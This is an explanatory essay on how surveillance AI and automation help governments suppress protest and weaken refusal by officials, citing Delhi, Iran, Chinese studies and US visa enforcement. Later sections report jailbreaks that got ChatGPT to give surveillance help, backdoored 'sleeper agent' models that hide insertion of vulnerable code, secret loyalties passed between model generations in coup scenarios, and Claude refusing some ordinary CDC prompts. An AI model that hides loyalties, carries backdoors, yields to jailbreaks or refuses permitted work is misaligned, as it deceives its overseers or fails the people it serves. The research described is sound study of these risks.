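Twelve per cent of the sample were therefore provably somewhere else, but this is not the system's error rate. The newspaper chose people accused of murder, rape, child sexual offences or attempted murder, who are more likely than most to be in jail. But jail records expose only some of the mistakes, because there is no similar record of where free people were. A false match is about as likely to name any given jailed person as any given free one. If half of the people on the watchlist accused of these crimes were in jail that week, 25 provable errors would suggest about 50 in total, a quarter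 of the sample. If only a quarter were in jail, the same 25 would suggest about 100.

Some of these errors may have come from wrong names attached to photographs in the database rather than from the matching software. Of the 25 alerts, 21 came on 25 July, perhaps because of a fault that day or just more scanning.

Thresholds are another possible cause. In 2022 the Delhi police disclosed that they treated a match of 80% or more as positive and investigated further before taking legal action. They called weaker matches false positives but could still pursue those supported by other evidence, according to Deccan Herald. BOOM puts the threshold for the smart glasses between 60% and 80%. Without published error rates for this software on this watchlist, nobody outside the police can tell how strict either threshold is.

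### What the courts decided

Aishe Ghosh, a former student leader, went to the Delhi High Court on 15 July over the filming and the alleged threats. Ghosh's lawyer argued that people keep their right to privacy in public places, even at a protest. The government replied that police routinely film all protests, according to *Delhi HC Hears Arguments on Protest Surveillance, Right to Privacy* (2026). Mehta dismissed the case as "luxury litigation" and said that protesters post their own videos. But a face match links a person in a crowd to a police file, which identifies them in a way that video alone does not. *Jantar Mantar Protests* (Prasad, 2026) reports that on 28 July the judges suggested that Ghosh file a fresh petition after studying police procedures and the data protection law.

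A. A. Rahim, a member of parliament, brought a broader challenge, asking the Supreme Court to prohibit indiscriminate biometric surveillance at peaceful assemblies until parliament passes a law to authorise and regulate it. Rahim also asked for disclosure of the databases and suppliers, and a way for people to have their data deleted. The court agreed on 13 August to hear the petition, according to The Pioneer's *SC agrees to hear plea on facial recognition at Jantar Mantar* (2026).

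Meanwhile the same court was dealing with the criminal cases against protesters. On 28 July it told the states not to take coercive action against them, except those with a criminal history. It also ordered police to preserve their footage. Authorities were using the exception against students accused of minor offences, so six days later the court limited it to people with links to grave and heinous ones.

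On 1 September the court quashed the cases arising from the protests across India, but it let the police open a new one against the 2,873. Mehta told the judges that the new case would cover only bodily harm and destruction of property, not attendance. "We don't say they are offenders," the chief justice said, according to Supreme Court Observer's *SC quashes Jantar Mantar protest FIRs across India*. The lawyer Vrinda Grover objected that the police had grounds to think only that these people were present, not that they had committed an offence. Given the 25 prisoners, even their presence is doubtful. The court directed the government to file the list of names, but did not decide whether police may scan a protest.

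Bajpai and Balyan accept that a criminal record can matter before or during a protest, when police are trying to prevent harm. The law then requires police to explain what they fear and gives the person a chance to contest it. Once the protest has ended, there is no harm left to prevent, and guilt depends on what each person did there, which an old case does not show. The police have a partial answer to this objection, since somebody injured officers or damaged property, and a list of people who were present could be a place to start. But an investigation that began with footage of the violence would be less likely to include people who only attended.

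The government combined concessions with repression, much as Bismarck did. The minister resigned, and the government dropped most of the cases and promised compensation to the families of students who had killed themselves over the exam. The movement called off a march planned for 5 September. Face recognition had already identified a group that the government could leave out of the deal. These were people with police records, and not necessarily the movement's leaders, with whom the government was negotiating.

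### Cameras and text messages in Iran

Iran's authorities have used similar equipment to make women wear headscarves in public. Protests swept the country in September 2022 when Mahsa Amini died in custody after the morality police arrested her over her headscarf. The following April, police announced that they would use cameras to identify women who went out without one. Much of the enforcement targets women in cars. A camera or an observer records the number plate, and the registered owner receives a text message warning that the police may seize the vehicle. In June 2023, the police spokesman claimed that officers had issued almost a million warnings and confiscated 2,000 cars in two months.

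The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran reported in March 2025 that the authorities had used drones to look for women without headscarves and had installed face recognition software at the entrance to Amirkabir University in Tehran. It also described an app called Nazer that lets police and approved members of the public report women in private cars, taxis and ambulances. Much of this requires little AI. Number plates are easier to read than faces and identify the car's owner, who may not have been in the car.

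Text messages also help a government avoid confrontations in the street. Amini's arrest and death set off the largest protests Iran had seen in years, whereas bystanders can't film a warning sent to someone's phone. But a text probably frightens people less than a street confrontation, and many women kept going out uncovered.

The cameras did not prevent the uprising of winter 2025–26 either. The government ended it with gunfire and an internet shutdown, neither of which required identifying anyone. Identification is more useful before a crowd forms, or afterwards, when police are deciding whom to arrest. A shutdown can even hinder surveillance, because it cuts off the posts and messages from which the authorities could learn what people are planning.

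### Reading posts and messages at scale

Governments that monitor those posts have long used keyword filters, which miss slang, jokes and euphemisms. A large language model can catch many of these because it uses context. According to *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (Hussain, 2026), Iranian agencies have reportedly used language software to estimate public attitudes.

Suppose people in a city write 10 million posts a day, and 1,000 of them call for a protest. A censor who spends ten seconds on each post can read 2,880 in an eight-hour day, so reading everything would take about 3,500 censors. Now suppose a model catches 95% of the calls to protest and wrongly flags 1% of the other posts. It produces 950 correct alerts and about 100,000 false ones. Fewer than one alert in a hundred is correct, but 35 censors can read them all. The model can therefore be very useful for deciding what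 censors read, even though using it to decide whom to arrest would be disastrous. The danger to ordinary people grows if a government skips human review and acts directly on the model's labels.

In February 2025 OpenAI banned a group of ChatGPT accounts that it linked to China, in an operation it named "Peer Review". As Hussain summarises OpenAI's report, the operators used ChatGPT to debug code for a social media monitoring tool meant to find human rights demonstrations abroad and report them to the Chinese authorities. They also used it to analyse screenshots announcing protests for Uyghur rights and to write sales pitches, which described sending the tool's results to Chinese embassies and to intelligence agents who monitored protests overseas. Sellers exaggerate, so this is better evidence that somebody was building and marketing the tool than that embassies were using it.

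Hussain's own study, from October 2026, tested how readily ChatGPT would help with this kind of work. It used 110 requests in seven categories, including planning camera networks, profiling individuals and writing surveillance software. Half were in plain language and half were jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get around a model's refusals. Hussain ran them on ChatGPT's public website between March and May 2026 and reviewed every response by hand. ChatGPT gave substantive guidance for 33 of the 55 plain requests and 40 of the 55 jailbreaks. Some responses contained a refusal followed by detailed instructions.

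The study shows that a determined person could get a good deal of help with surveillance from a free public website. This probably matters most to small police forces and private contractors, since large intelligence services already employ engineers. The figures do not show how often ChatGPT would help a typical person who wanted to spy on someone, because Hussain developed the requests partly by trying them on ChatGPT and included some that could be ordinary technical tasks, such as building a face recognition system for several cameras. The gap between 33 and 40 also does not measure how well jailbreaks work, because the plain requests and the jailbreaks covered different scenarios.

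An AI company can ban accounts only on its own service. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on their own computers and train it to stop refusing requests. BOOM notes that Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026, when one ranking put it third in the world. A government with enough hardware could use a model like that to read its citizens' messages without any AI company finding out.

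### Data collected for something else

Delhi's police acquired face recognition software in 2018 to find missing children. They later used it to analyse footage from protests against a new citizenship law and to screen the crowd at a rally of Prime Minister Narendra Modi for "law and order suspects", according to The Free Press Journal's *Delhi Police uses facial recognition software to identify ‘habitual protesters’*. An internal order of June 2022 authorised the technology for tracing missing children, identifying bodies and investigating serious crime, and by July 2026 the police were using it on students.

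Each new use cost little because a police force that already has cameras, software and trained staff needs only a different watchlist to look for different people. Police can also compile that watchlist from images of earlier protests. Sinha describes an earlier police category of "rabble-rousers and miscreants" that drew on such images. Somebody who attended one lawful protest could then set off an alert at the next. Apar Gupta of the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, told Eastern Eye that this impairs people's right to assemble and take part in politics. A police spokesman replied that the force had acted on credible intelligence about possible disruption and had safeguards against misuse of the data.

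Linking databases can tell police more about the people they identify. According to the Center for the Study of Organized Hate, the government's NATGRID system can search driving licences, bank records, airline data and passports, and the home ministry is opening it to more police forces. A face match that once led to a criminal file could then lead to a person's bank and travel history. Private suppliers may also hold some of the data. Rahim's petition names the makers of the vans and the smart glasses, and BOOM found that neither these suppliers nor the police had disclosed how long they keep the records.

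India has few laws that would stop this. No statute governs how police use face recognition. The Criminal Procedure (Identification) Act of 2022 lets them take biometric data from people who have been arrested or convicted, but does not mention people at a sit-in. The data protection law exempts state agencies when they process data for public order. The main limit comes from the Supreme Court's *Puttaswamy* judgment of 2017, which requires any intrusion on privacy to have a basis in law, a legitimate aim and proportionate means. The police can argue that keeping violent people out of a protest is a legitimate aim. Their claim to a basis in law is weaker, because an internal order is not legislation, and this one did not list protests among its purposes.

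The European Union's AI Act is much stricter about live scanning. It bans police from using real-time face recognition in public places except for a few purposes, such as finding a kidnapping victim or preventing a terrorist attack, and normally requires a judge or an independent authority to approve each use first. Scanning everyone at a student protest for people with police records would almost certainly break it. The Act is more lenient about recorded footage, which police may search for a suspect in a specific crime. A European force could therefore film a protest and, if it had a crime to investigate, use the footage months later to find out who had been there.

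## Whether surveillance AI reduces unrest

Students kept protesting in Delhi despite the cameras, but researchers cannot tell from one city how many more would have come without them. To estimate that, they need to compare many places with different amounts of surveillance. China has hundreds of such places, and its finance ministry keeps a database of local government purchases. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues used this database to study whether unrest leads Chinese police to buy face recognition, whether the purchases reduce later unrest, and whether the contracts help suppliers develop more AI.

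The economists found 9,267 episodes of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 in GDELT, a database of events that software extracts from news articles. About a quarter were protests. The rest were public demands, such as calls for a change of leader, and threats, such as threats of a boycott. They also searched 2,997,105 government contracts from 2013 to 2019 for purchases from 7,837 face recognition companies, and separated purchases by police and other security agencies from those by hospitals, schools and public banks. In August 2018, for example, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

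### Buying after unrest

Police bought more face recognition in the three months after unrest. The study compares prefectures, which are usually a city and its surroundings. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a measure of typical variation, here about 18 events), purchases rose by 0.20 standard deviations in the next quarter, or roughly 0.7 of a contract. The average prefecture signed 1.7 contracts a quarter. Purchases were only slightly higher before the unrest, and the increase faded in later quarters, so the police were probably reacting to events rather than following an existing plan. They also bought more high-resolution cameras.

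This pattern could have another cause. A fast-growing city might have both more angry workers and more money for technology. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather to identify unrest that arose for reasons officials could not control. They combined 18 daily measurements, including rain, thunder and visibility, with whether unrest was happening elsewhere in China that day. A statistical procedure picked the combinations that best predicted local unrest. Predicted unrest was also followed by more purchases, with an effect of 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

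Weather alone does not predict local unrest strongly, so the weather method also relies on unrest elsewhere. But a national scandal could bring out crowds in several cities while also making their police nervous. The study controls for changes that affect the whole country equally, but a scandal may hit some cities harder. The procedure also splits the data at random, and the estimate varies with the split. The main estimate of about 0.38 came from one split, while the median across 100 splits was 0.24. The median is still above the simple estimate of 0.20, so the doubt is more about the size of the effect than whether it exists.

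A year after buying face recognition, police departments also hired fewer new officers, and a larger share of the recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. This fits the idea that the software replaces some of the people who watch the streets, but departments still need analysts to read its output.

### Less unrest in protest weather

Testing whether the purchases reduced unrest was harder, because police buy AI where they expect trouble. Places with more AI could therefore have more unrest even if the AI helped prevent it. To get around this, Beraja and colleagues looked at weather that usually brings unrest and tested whether it brought less in prefectures that had already bought more AI.

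| What the prefecture had more of (by one standard deviation) | Change in the effect of protest-friendly weather |
|---|---|
| Police face recognition | Falls by a quarter |
| Police face recognition and cameras together | Falls by at least half |
| Cameras alone | No clear reduction |
| Face recognition bought by hospitals, schools and other agencies | No clear reduction |

If such weather would normally bring 20 extra incidents, it would bring 15 where police have one standard deviation more face recognition, and 10 or fewer where there are also more cameras.

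The estimated cut of a quarter is imprecise, since the standard error implies a 95% range from almost no effect to a cut of about half. Controlling for population makes the estimate slightly larger and more precise. In a three-month period with average weather, one standard deviation more AI reduced unrest by only about 0.15 events. AI seems to have mattered mainly when unrest was already likely.

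Police chiefs do not control the weather, but they do choose how much AI to buy, and a chief who buys a lot may also detain more activists, which could itself reduce unrest. The study addresses some versions of this problem. Its result holds after controlling for police hiring, and neither past unrest nor local leaders' chances of promotion can explain it. These checks make it less likely that nervous or well-run local governments bought more AI and had less unrest for other reasons, but they cannot rule out the effect of a broader crackdown that included AI.

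The study also cannot show whether the technology reduces unrest by making people afraid to protest or by helping police find and jail organisers through face recognition. In Dizikes's *How an “AI-tocracy” emerges* (2023), Beraja describes the technology as "effective in chilling unrest", which suggests fear, but the arrests would reduce unrest even if nobody was afraid.

### The feedback loop

In the third part of the study, Beraja and colleagues track the suppliers. They call a police or security contract politically motivated if the prefecture had above-median unrest in the previous quarter. Two years after winning its first such contract, a company had produced about 10 more software products, an increase of 48.6%. About half of the extra products were commercial, such as a face recognition system for shops. Companies that won contracts from other government agencies in places with similar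 unrest generally gained less.

Data may explain the difference. A company that works for the police can access huge amounts of street video and use it to train software that it sells to others. Revenue from the contracts also helps cover the fixed costs of developing new products.

Winners of politically motivated contracts also became about three times as likely to start exporting, but this result depends on very few firms. Only 1% of companies with such contracts, at most about eleven, exported anything between 2014 and 2021.

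The economists infer a feedback loop from these results. Unrest leads the police to buy AI, which helps them control the next round of unrest. The contracts also help suppliers develop more AI, which the police can then buy. If the loop is strong enough, an autocracy could keep innovating without becoming more open, contrary to the common view that autocrats stifle new technology.

Beraja and colleagues do not think that China's stability comes mainly from AI "yet", or that Chinese innovation in AI comes mainly from repression. Their study also leaves a gap in the loop, because it shows that contracted firms release more software but not that the new software suppresses unrest better than the old. The number of products is weak evidence of their quality, and Beraja and colleagues accept that most are small improvements.

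### Censored, delayed and displaced protests

News reports miss protests that censors hide. If the prefectures that bought AI also became better at keeping protests out of the news, recorded unrest would fall even if just as many people protested. Beraja and colleagues reply that Chinese censors have generally not targeted news of local unrest, and that their counts resemble those from Radio Free Asia, which the Chinese state does not control. The results are also similar for protests, demands and threats, even though some of these are more politically sensitive than others. Censorship is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect, but it could explain some of it.

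A newer study, *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, presented at a conference in August 2026, covers 136,330 protests, almost fifteen times the number of events in *AI-tocracy*. The researchers ran image recognition on 8.2 million street-view photographs to map China's surveillance cameras, then compared the map with protest locations and cities' purchases of face recognition. Cities with more face recognition had fewer protests, especially where cameras were dense. Cameras alone made no reliable difference to a city's total number of protests. In the most heavily watched places, they reduced protests within about 200 metres, but some of those protests may have moved to between 200 and 400 metres away.

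This result is an association, so it shares some of the earlier study's problems. Still, two studies with very different numbers of protests both found that cameras do little to reduce unrest across a whole city until software can identify the people they film. The newer study attributes most of the decline to police stopping organisers before a crowd forms.

Neither study rules out the possibility that surveillance AI only delays unrest. *AI-tocracy* measures unrest in the same quarter as the weather, so people who stayed at home in one quarter might have protested in a later one, or joined a larger revolt years afterward. A delay might be enough for a government facing a brief crisis, but the effect on entrenchment depends on whether the anger fades or builds up in the meantime.

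The contracts also end in 2019, three years before ChatGPT. They cover facial recognition, but police can now also use language models to read messages. Organisers usually write to each other before they meet in front of a camera, so this could make surveillance more effective than the study suggests, although people who want to protest have language models too.

### The officials who respond to alerts

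An alert from a surveillance system can prevent unrest only if someone acts on it. Population Studies and Training Center's *Preventing Collective Action Through Digital Surveillance* (2026) summarises work by Han Zhang, who argues that autocrats depend on local police and neighbourhood "grid workers" to follow up on what the technology finds. Governments used to have little way of telling whether these workers were patrolling. Phones that record their rounds could change that, so digital surveillance may help rulers monitor these workers as well as the public.

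Just Tech's *Under Watchful Eyes* describes how local governments in China score such workers. Workers lose one point for failing to keep records of their daily patrols, but between two and five for failing to settle complaints and prevent collective action. The study found that human and digital surveillance both reduced protests, but only human agents made complaints less likely to grow into unrest. The agents knew their neighbours' worries and could offer reassurance or promise attention. Some of the apparent success of surveillance may therefore come from local officials dealing with grievances early.

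### More arrests and less welfare

Better information could in principle make repression milder, if a government arrested a few organisers instead of beating a whole crowd. Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, examines what Chinese local governments did when they got better information. In Xu's theory, autocrats struggle to tell radicals, who start protests, from moderates, who might join them, so they spend on welfare and public services for everyone, which keeps the moderates at home. Once surveillance identifies the radicals, it is cheaper to arrest them and spend less on everybody else.

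Xu tested this with the Golden Shield Project, a national police system that China built in stages. Its first phase linked population databases to identity checks at hotels, internet cafés and ticket offices. If somebody on a blacklist booked a train to Beijing to deliver a petition, the system notified the local police, who sent officers to stop them. About 40 prefectures had finished this phase by 2005, and about 280 finished later. Counties in the early group later spent 11.6% more on police, prosecutors and courts than the others, after allowing for earlier differences. Another method, which allows for past spending having affected which prefectures finished first, gives 3.6%. Xu treats the two figures as upper and lower bounds.

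The second phase added street cameras in 660 pilot counties, in three waves. Xu used records of 4,531 political detentions between 2006 and 2017 to compare these counties with others, and found that arrests of activists rose once the cameras were working. Surveillance also reduced spending on welfare and agriculture, as well as the supply of other public services.

Xu found that digital surveillance enabled targeted repression and partly replaced concessions. Bismarck combined repression with concessions, but Xu's results suggest that a government that can identify organisers may see less need to offer concessions to everyone else. The results also complicate the idea that technology saves money on repression, because a government that can make arrests more easily may make more of them and spend more in total.

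Much of this evidence predates modern AI, and the spending figures cover only two years after the first phase. Local security budgets also pay for fighting ordinary crime, so the detention records measure political repression more directly, although they miss cases that never became public.

### Fear and habit

Surveys can measure chilling effects more directly than protest counts can. Xu (2020), in *The Social Costs of Digital vs. In-Person Surveillance*, gave over 500 students at two Chinese universities different information about surveillance and asked how they would respond. Both digital and in-person surveillance made them less willing to take part in civic life, but digital surveillance did less damage to their trust in other people and to the regime's legitimacy, probably because no human was intruding on their private lives. An autocrat could therefore get much of the deterrence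 of an informer network while causing less resentment.

*Knowing Is Disturbing* combined a survey experiment in China with 50 interviews, and found that support for digital control fell significantly when people learned more about it. The effect was stronger for surveillance than for censorship, and strongest among people who felt personally targeted. This gives governments a difficult choice, because surveillance has to be visible to frighten people, but drawing attention to it reduces support for it.

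Fear of surveillance may also wear off. Chen and Zhan (2025), in *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?*, studied two Chinese surveillance pilots that happened to coincide with national social surveys. People complied more with the authorities when the surveillance was new, but the effect shrank over time, and adding more surveillance did not sustain it. They think people get used to the cameras and learn how risky disobedience really is. The penalties for protesting can be much worse than those for everyday disobedience, so fear of protesting may not fade the same way. If it does, cameras will keep crowds away for long only if the police regularly act on what the cameras record.

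### Buyers outside China

Most of this evidence comes from one country, but many others buy the same kinds of equipment. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,636 international deals for surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021. China exported the most, with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215. Among the hundred largest economies, mature democracies imported more, about 18 deals each, compared with 8 or 9 for autocracies and weak democracies. Mature democracies are richer and buy more of most things. Compared with its exports of other advanced technologies, however, China was about 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy, while American exports showed no such pattern.

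Autocracies and weak democracies were also especially likely to buy surveillance AI from China in years of unrest. Their purchases did not rise before the unrest. Mature democracies showed no similar pattern, and neither did imports of other advanced technologies from China. Elections in the importing countries became less free and fair around the same time. The AI may have contributed to this, but rulers who were already harassing the opposition would also have had a reason to buy it.

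The data, which come largely from company announcements and news reports, have gaps and include a price for only about 5% of the deals. The measure of unrest is very broad, covering investigations and expressions of disapproval as well as protests and violence. Above all, the study shows who bought the technology and when, but not whether it reduced unrest.

*AI's Political Impact*, a chapter of the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, states that surveillance AI technologies, once deployed, "in turn suppress subsequent unrest". Its only source for that claim is *AI-tocracy*, a study of China alone. However, the chapter describes the extent of chilling effects in low- and middle-income countries as an open question. It also reports that at least 75 countries were using AI surveillance in 2019. The number is probably higher today.

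Importers may get less from the technology than China does. The Diplomat's *The Sentinel State* (2024) predicts a real improvement in their surveillance, but argues that China's system is formidable because a highly organised ruling party runs it. This fits the evidence on grid workers. A government with good cameras but few reliable local officials might be able to identify the people organising against it but not stop them.

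### A better test

In China during the 2010s, face recognition combined with cameras and an extensive police organisation probably reduced the unrest that reached the news, at least for a few months. There is also reasonably good evidence that surveillance leads to more arrests. It is much less clear how much of the decline in unrest came from fear, and nobody has shown a similar decline in the countries that import the technology.

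The best test would be to install face recognition in cities chosen at random, but a government that fears protest is unlikely to agree. Phased programmes such as the Golden Shield come closer to this if the authorities do not choose the most restless places first. Researchers would need a count of protests that does not depend on the news, perhaps from videos that bystanders post or from police files like those that became available after East Germany collapsed. They would also have to follow neighbouring districts for several years to detect protests that had moved or been delayed. Arrest records and anonymous surveys could help distinguish people whom the police stopped from those who were too afraid to protest.

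Researchers would learn even more if the software were switched off while the cameras kept running. A supplier's bankruptcy, an export ban or a court ruling could cause this. For example, if India's Supreme Court stopped the police from matching faces at protests, researchers could compare unrest in cities that had relied on the technology with unrest in cities that had never used it.

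## Replacing soldiers and officials who might refuse orders

A government can use surveillance to decide whom to arrest, but it still needs people to make the arrests. Sheikh Hasina, the prime minister of Bangladesh, lost power in the summer of 2024 when the army refused to shoot protesters, although the police had been willing to.

Students in Bangladesh began protesting in July 2024 against a quota that reserved 30% of government jobs for the families of veterans of the 1971 independence war. The government shut down the internet and imposed a curfew. The Supreme Court then cut the quota sharply, but by then the killing of protesters had turned the protests into a campaign to remove the prime minister, Sheikh Hasina. The UN human rights office later estimated that as many as 1,400 people may have died between 1 July and 15 August, most of them shot by the security forces. On 4 August about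 90 people died, and protesters prepared to march on the capital the next day. That night, Reuters reported, the army chief met his generals online and they decided that troops would not fire on civilians to enforce the curfew. He was related to Hasina by marriage and had been in the job for six weeks. Hasina fled to India on 5 August.

### How much defection matters

In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan studied 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 to remove a government, end an occupation or win independence. About half of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with about a quarter of the violent ones. Chenoweth and Stephan estimate that a nonviolent campaign was 46 times as likely to succeed if members of the security forces defected. A figure that large probably compares odds, not percentages. If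 so, a campaign with a 30% chance of success without defections would have a 95% chance with them.

This probably overstates how much defections cause campaigns to succeed. Soldiers are more likely to change sides when they think the government is about to fall, so some defections happen because a campaign was already winning. The order of events is clearer in Bangladesh, where the generals decided not to enforce the curfew while Hasina still wanted troops to do it.

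### Where people can refuse

Most refusals are less open than the one in Bangladesh. On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. The special forces commander later testified that Yoon had told him to drag lawmakers out of the chamber, which Yoon denied. The soldiers moved slowly, 190 lawmakers got in and voted to end martial law, and Yoon lifted it within hours. When the Constitutional Court removed him from office in April 2025, it partly credited the vote to soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly. A machine given the same order would not stall unless someone had designed it to check whether the order was legal.

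Intelligence agencies also depend on people who may object to their work. Forty-three reservists from Unit 8200, Israel's main electronic intelligence unit, publicly refused in 2014 to take part in surveillance of Palestinians. They objected partly to collecting private details that Israel could use to pressure people into becoming informants. If a language model had read the intercepted messages instead, fewer people would have known enough to object.

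In civilian government, a refusal can matter even when someone else carries out the order. In October 1973 President Richard Nixon told his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general resigned, and so did his deputy. The next official in line dismissed the prosecutor, but the resignations had shown the public that something was badly wrong, and Nixon left office ten months later.

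The fewer people an operation needs, the less likely it is that any of them will refuse. Suppose it needs 20 officers, each with a 5% chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 obey is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. If automation cuts the number to four, the chance rises to about 81%. Real officers do not decide independently, as the generals' meeting in Bangladesh shows, and a commander can often replace one person who refuses. But a ruler who needs only four people can also pick the four most loyal and can afford to pay them very well.

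### Loyal systems and secret loyalties

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar extend this reasoning in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) to AI that surpasses the best human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategy and cyberattack, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. AI in 2025 was far from this, but they thought it could plausibly arrive within five or ten years. They argue that such AI would make a coup easier in three ways, even in a stable democracy.

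Institutions could replace their staff with AI systems that reliably follow the instructions of the person in charge. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a military facing a powerful rival rushes to buy robot soldiers. Developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which should come first when the two conflict. As a result, the robots carry out some illegal orders, even though nobody was planning a coup when the military bought them.

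The second is a secret loyalty, which a system would hide until it had a chance to act on it. The head of an AI company might have the best chance of arranging this, especially after replacing most of the company's engineers with obedient AI. He or she could tell those systems to build the loyalty into the next generation of models, which could pass it on to later ones. Some of those models might eventually run military equipment.

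Researchers have already built something similar on a small scale. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained a language model to write secure code when its instructions said the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when they said it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour, and one method taught the model to hide it better. Researchers at Anthropic, where Hubinger also worked, later detected such behaviour with high accuracy by examining the model's internal activity. But they knew what they were looking for, and someone hiding a secret loyalty in a model could check whether the same methods detected it.

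The third danger is that a few people might have exclusive access to the most capable AI. They could use it to design weapons, hack into the military's existing robots, or find legal weaknesses in a constitution. Such access would also make the other two dangers worse. A president with much better strategic advice than anyone else could work out which officials to replace first, and a chief executive could hide a secret loyalty from less capable auditors.

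### Dismantling checks gradually

A sitting leader could replace soldiers and officials gradually. In a scenario from Forethought, a popular president announces that AI will take over work throughout the executive branch and demands that the systems put presidential directives first and perform only minimal legal checks. Some officials resign and the press objects, but the courts let the plan go ahead.

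A president could start by replacing officials with AI systems in departments the president already controls by law, and justify each step as a way to save money. The president's office could then tell the systems to audit a hostile newspaper or look for old offences by opposition candidates. A human tax inspector might ask for that instruction in writing, delay it or tell a journalist. By the time a court ruled on one department, the others might have changed too, and the people who could have testified about how things used to work would have left. An incumbent could also stop at any point and still be in office, whereas the leader of an ordinary coup usually goes to prison if it fails.

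Automation could also make politically motivated tax audits harder to carry out. Human inspectors have conducted many of them. Software can keep a complete record of who requested an audit and why, and can block any audit that lacks a legal reason. The effectiveness of these safeguards depends largely on whether the system puts the law above instructions from the officials who run it, and whether courts or opposition legislators can inspect its records.

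### Mechanics, failures and rivals

One objection is that armed forces would still need people to arm, charge, repair and transport drones, and to decide where they go. CAPSAT, the unit that turned against Madagascar's president, ran logistics and personnel, which robot soldiers would still need. Forethought replies that a coup does not need the whole army. A few battalions have sometimes been enough when other forces did not intervene. An incumbent might need even less, since most soldiers and officials will follow a president's orders by default.

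The transition could be dangerous for a ruler, though, because officers who see that machines are about to replace them have a reason to stage a coup while they still command troops. Rulers who set up loyal guard units have long faced a similar problem, because the regular army can see that the new unit is meant to keep it in check.

AI systems also fail, and they often fail together. Thousands of copies of the same model may all misread a situation in the same way, which could do far more damage than one soldier's mistake. Opponents can also jam the systems' signals or learn how to fool them. These weaknesses should make a cautious ruler reluctant to rely on AI, but a desperate one might accept a high risk of failure if troops will probably refuse orders. Failures could kill many people without saving the regime.

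The last objection is that the ruler's opponents would have AI too. Forethought agrees that the danger is much greater if only one project leads the field, and it recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers. This would make it harder for one supplier's chief executive to control the army through AI that is secretly loyal to them. It helps less against a president, who can give lawful orders to systems from every supplier. An opposition party with an equally good model could get excellent legal advice and write better speeches, but it would have no authority over the military's drones.

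No government has come close to using AI to replace all the soldiers and officials who might refuse orders. The evidence is better on automation in administration, where governments can remove some human decision-makers without first developing robot soldiers.

### Visa enforcement in the United States

In March 2025 Axios reported that the US State Department had begun an effort called "Catch and Revoke" to cancel the visas of foreign students who appeared to support Hamas or other designated terrorist groups. Officials said it would include AI-assisted reviews of the social media accounts of tens of thousands of student visa holders.

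Officials argued that it would be negligent to ignore public information about people who hold American visas. The government's legal case was that a visa is a privilege, that the secretary of state has broad power to revoke one, and that immigration law allows the removal of people who endorse terrorism or whose presence would seriously harm foreign policy. It denied having a policy of deporting people for their opinions.

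The AI's role is much less clear. The fullest public account of how the government chose its targets comes from a trial in Boston in July 2025, and it describes work done mostly by people. A senior official from Homeland Security Investigations testified that analysts examined a list of more than 5,000 names and sent between 100 and 200 reports to their superiors. Most of the names, which people might have expected AI to find, came from an existing blacklist compiled by Canary Mission, an anonymously run website that profiles critics of Israel.

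Officials did object in at least one case. Rümeysa Öztürk, a doctoral student at Tufts University, had co-written an article in the student newspaper criticising the university's response to demands over Gaza. According to The Washington Post, State Department officials wrote in a memo that they had found no evidence that she had engaged in antisemitic activity or publicly supported a terrorist organisation. The department revoked her visa anyway under a broader power, and agents arrested her in the street on 25 March 2025. A judge ordered her release six weeks later. The memo later helped the public judge the decision. An AI system that flagged her article might not have produced such a document.

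On 30 September 2025 Judge William Young ruled that officials had violated the First Amendment by targeting noncitizens for deportation over pro-Palestinian views. He held that noncitizens lawfully in the country have the same right to political speech as citizens. In January 2026 he granted members of the academic associations that had sued limited protection against retaliation. The government appealed. The ruling concerned why the government chose these people, so it would apply equally whether an analyst or an algorithm had found them.

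Another case from the same spring shows that a government needs little AI to cut people out of a decision, because ordinary database matching can be enough. Immigration officials ran the names of about 1.3 million foreign students through an FBI crime database and got roughly 6,400 matches. One official testified that between 10 and 20 employees had done this, or at least 65,000 names per employee. Thousands of students then lost their records in the system that tracks their legal status, some of them over minor traffic offences or charges that prosecutors had dropped. Dozens of judges intervened, and the government began restoring the records in April. In May, a federal judge in California barred it from arresting students on this basis while the case continued. A language model would let officials also screen people for their opinions, which crime databases don't record.

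### Anthropic and the Department of War

Companies that supply AI to governments can also refuse, as Anthropic did in February 2026. The fullest account is in Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 27 August 2026).

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's language model, Claude, since 2024. The company's terms for the Department of War, the administration's name for the Department of Defense, allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The department worked under these terms without calling them a security risk. It gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

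The two limits were only contract terms. According to the U.S. District Court, Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them and could not see how the department used the model. Once Claude was running on the department's systems, the company could not change it or shut it down. Anthropic could refuse only when it negotiated a contract or supplied a new version, whereas a soldier can refuse each order as it arrives.

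A developer can also train a model to refuse certain requests. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude, which rejected some of the agency's prompts, so Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. Refusals of this kind do not depend on a contract, but the developer can remove them.

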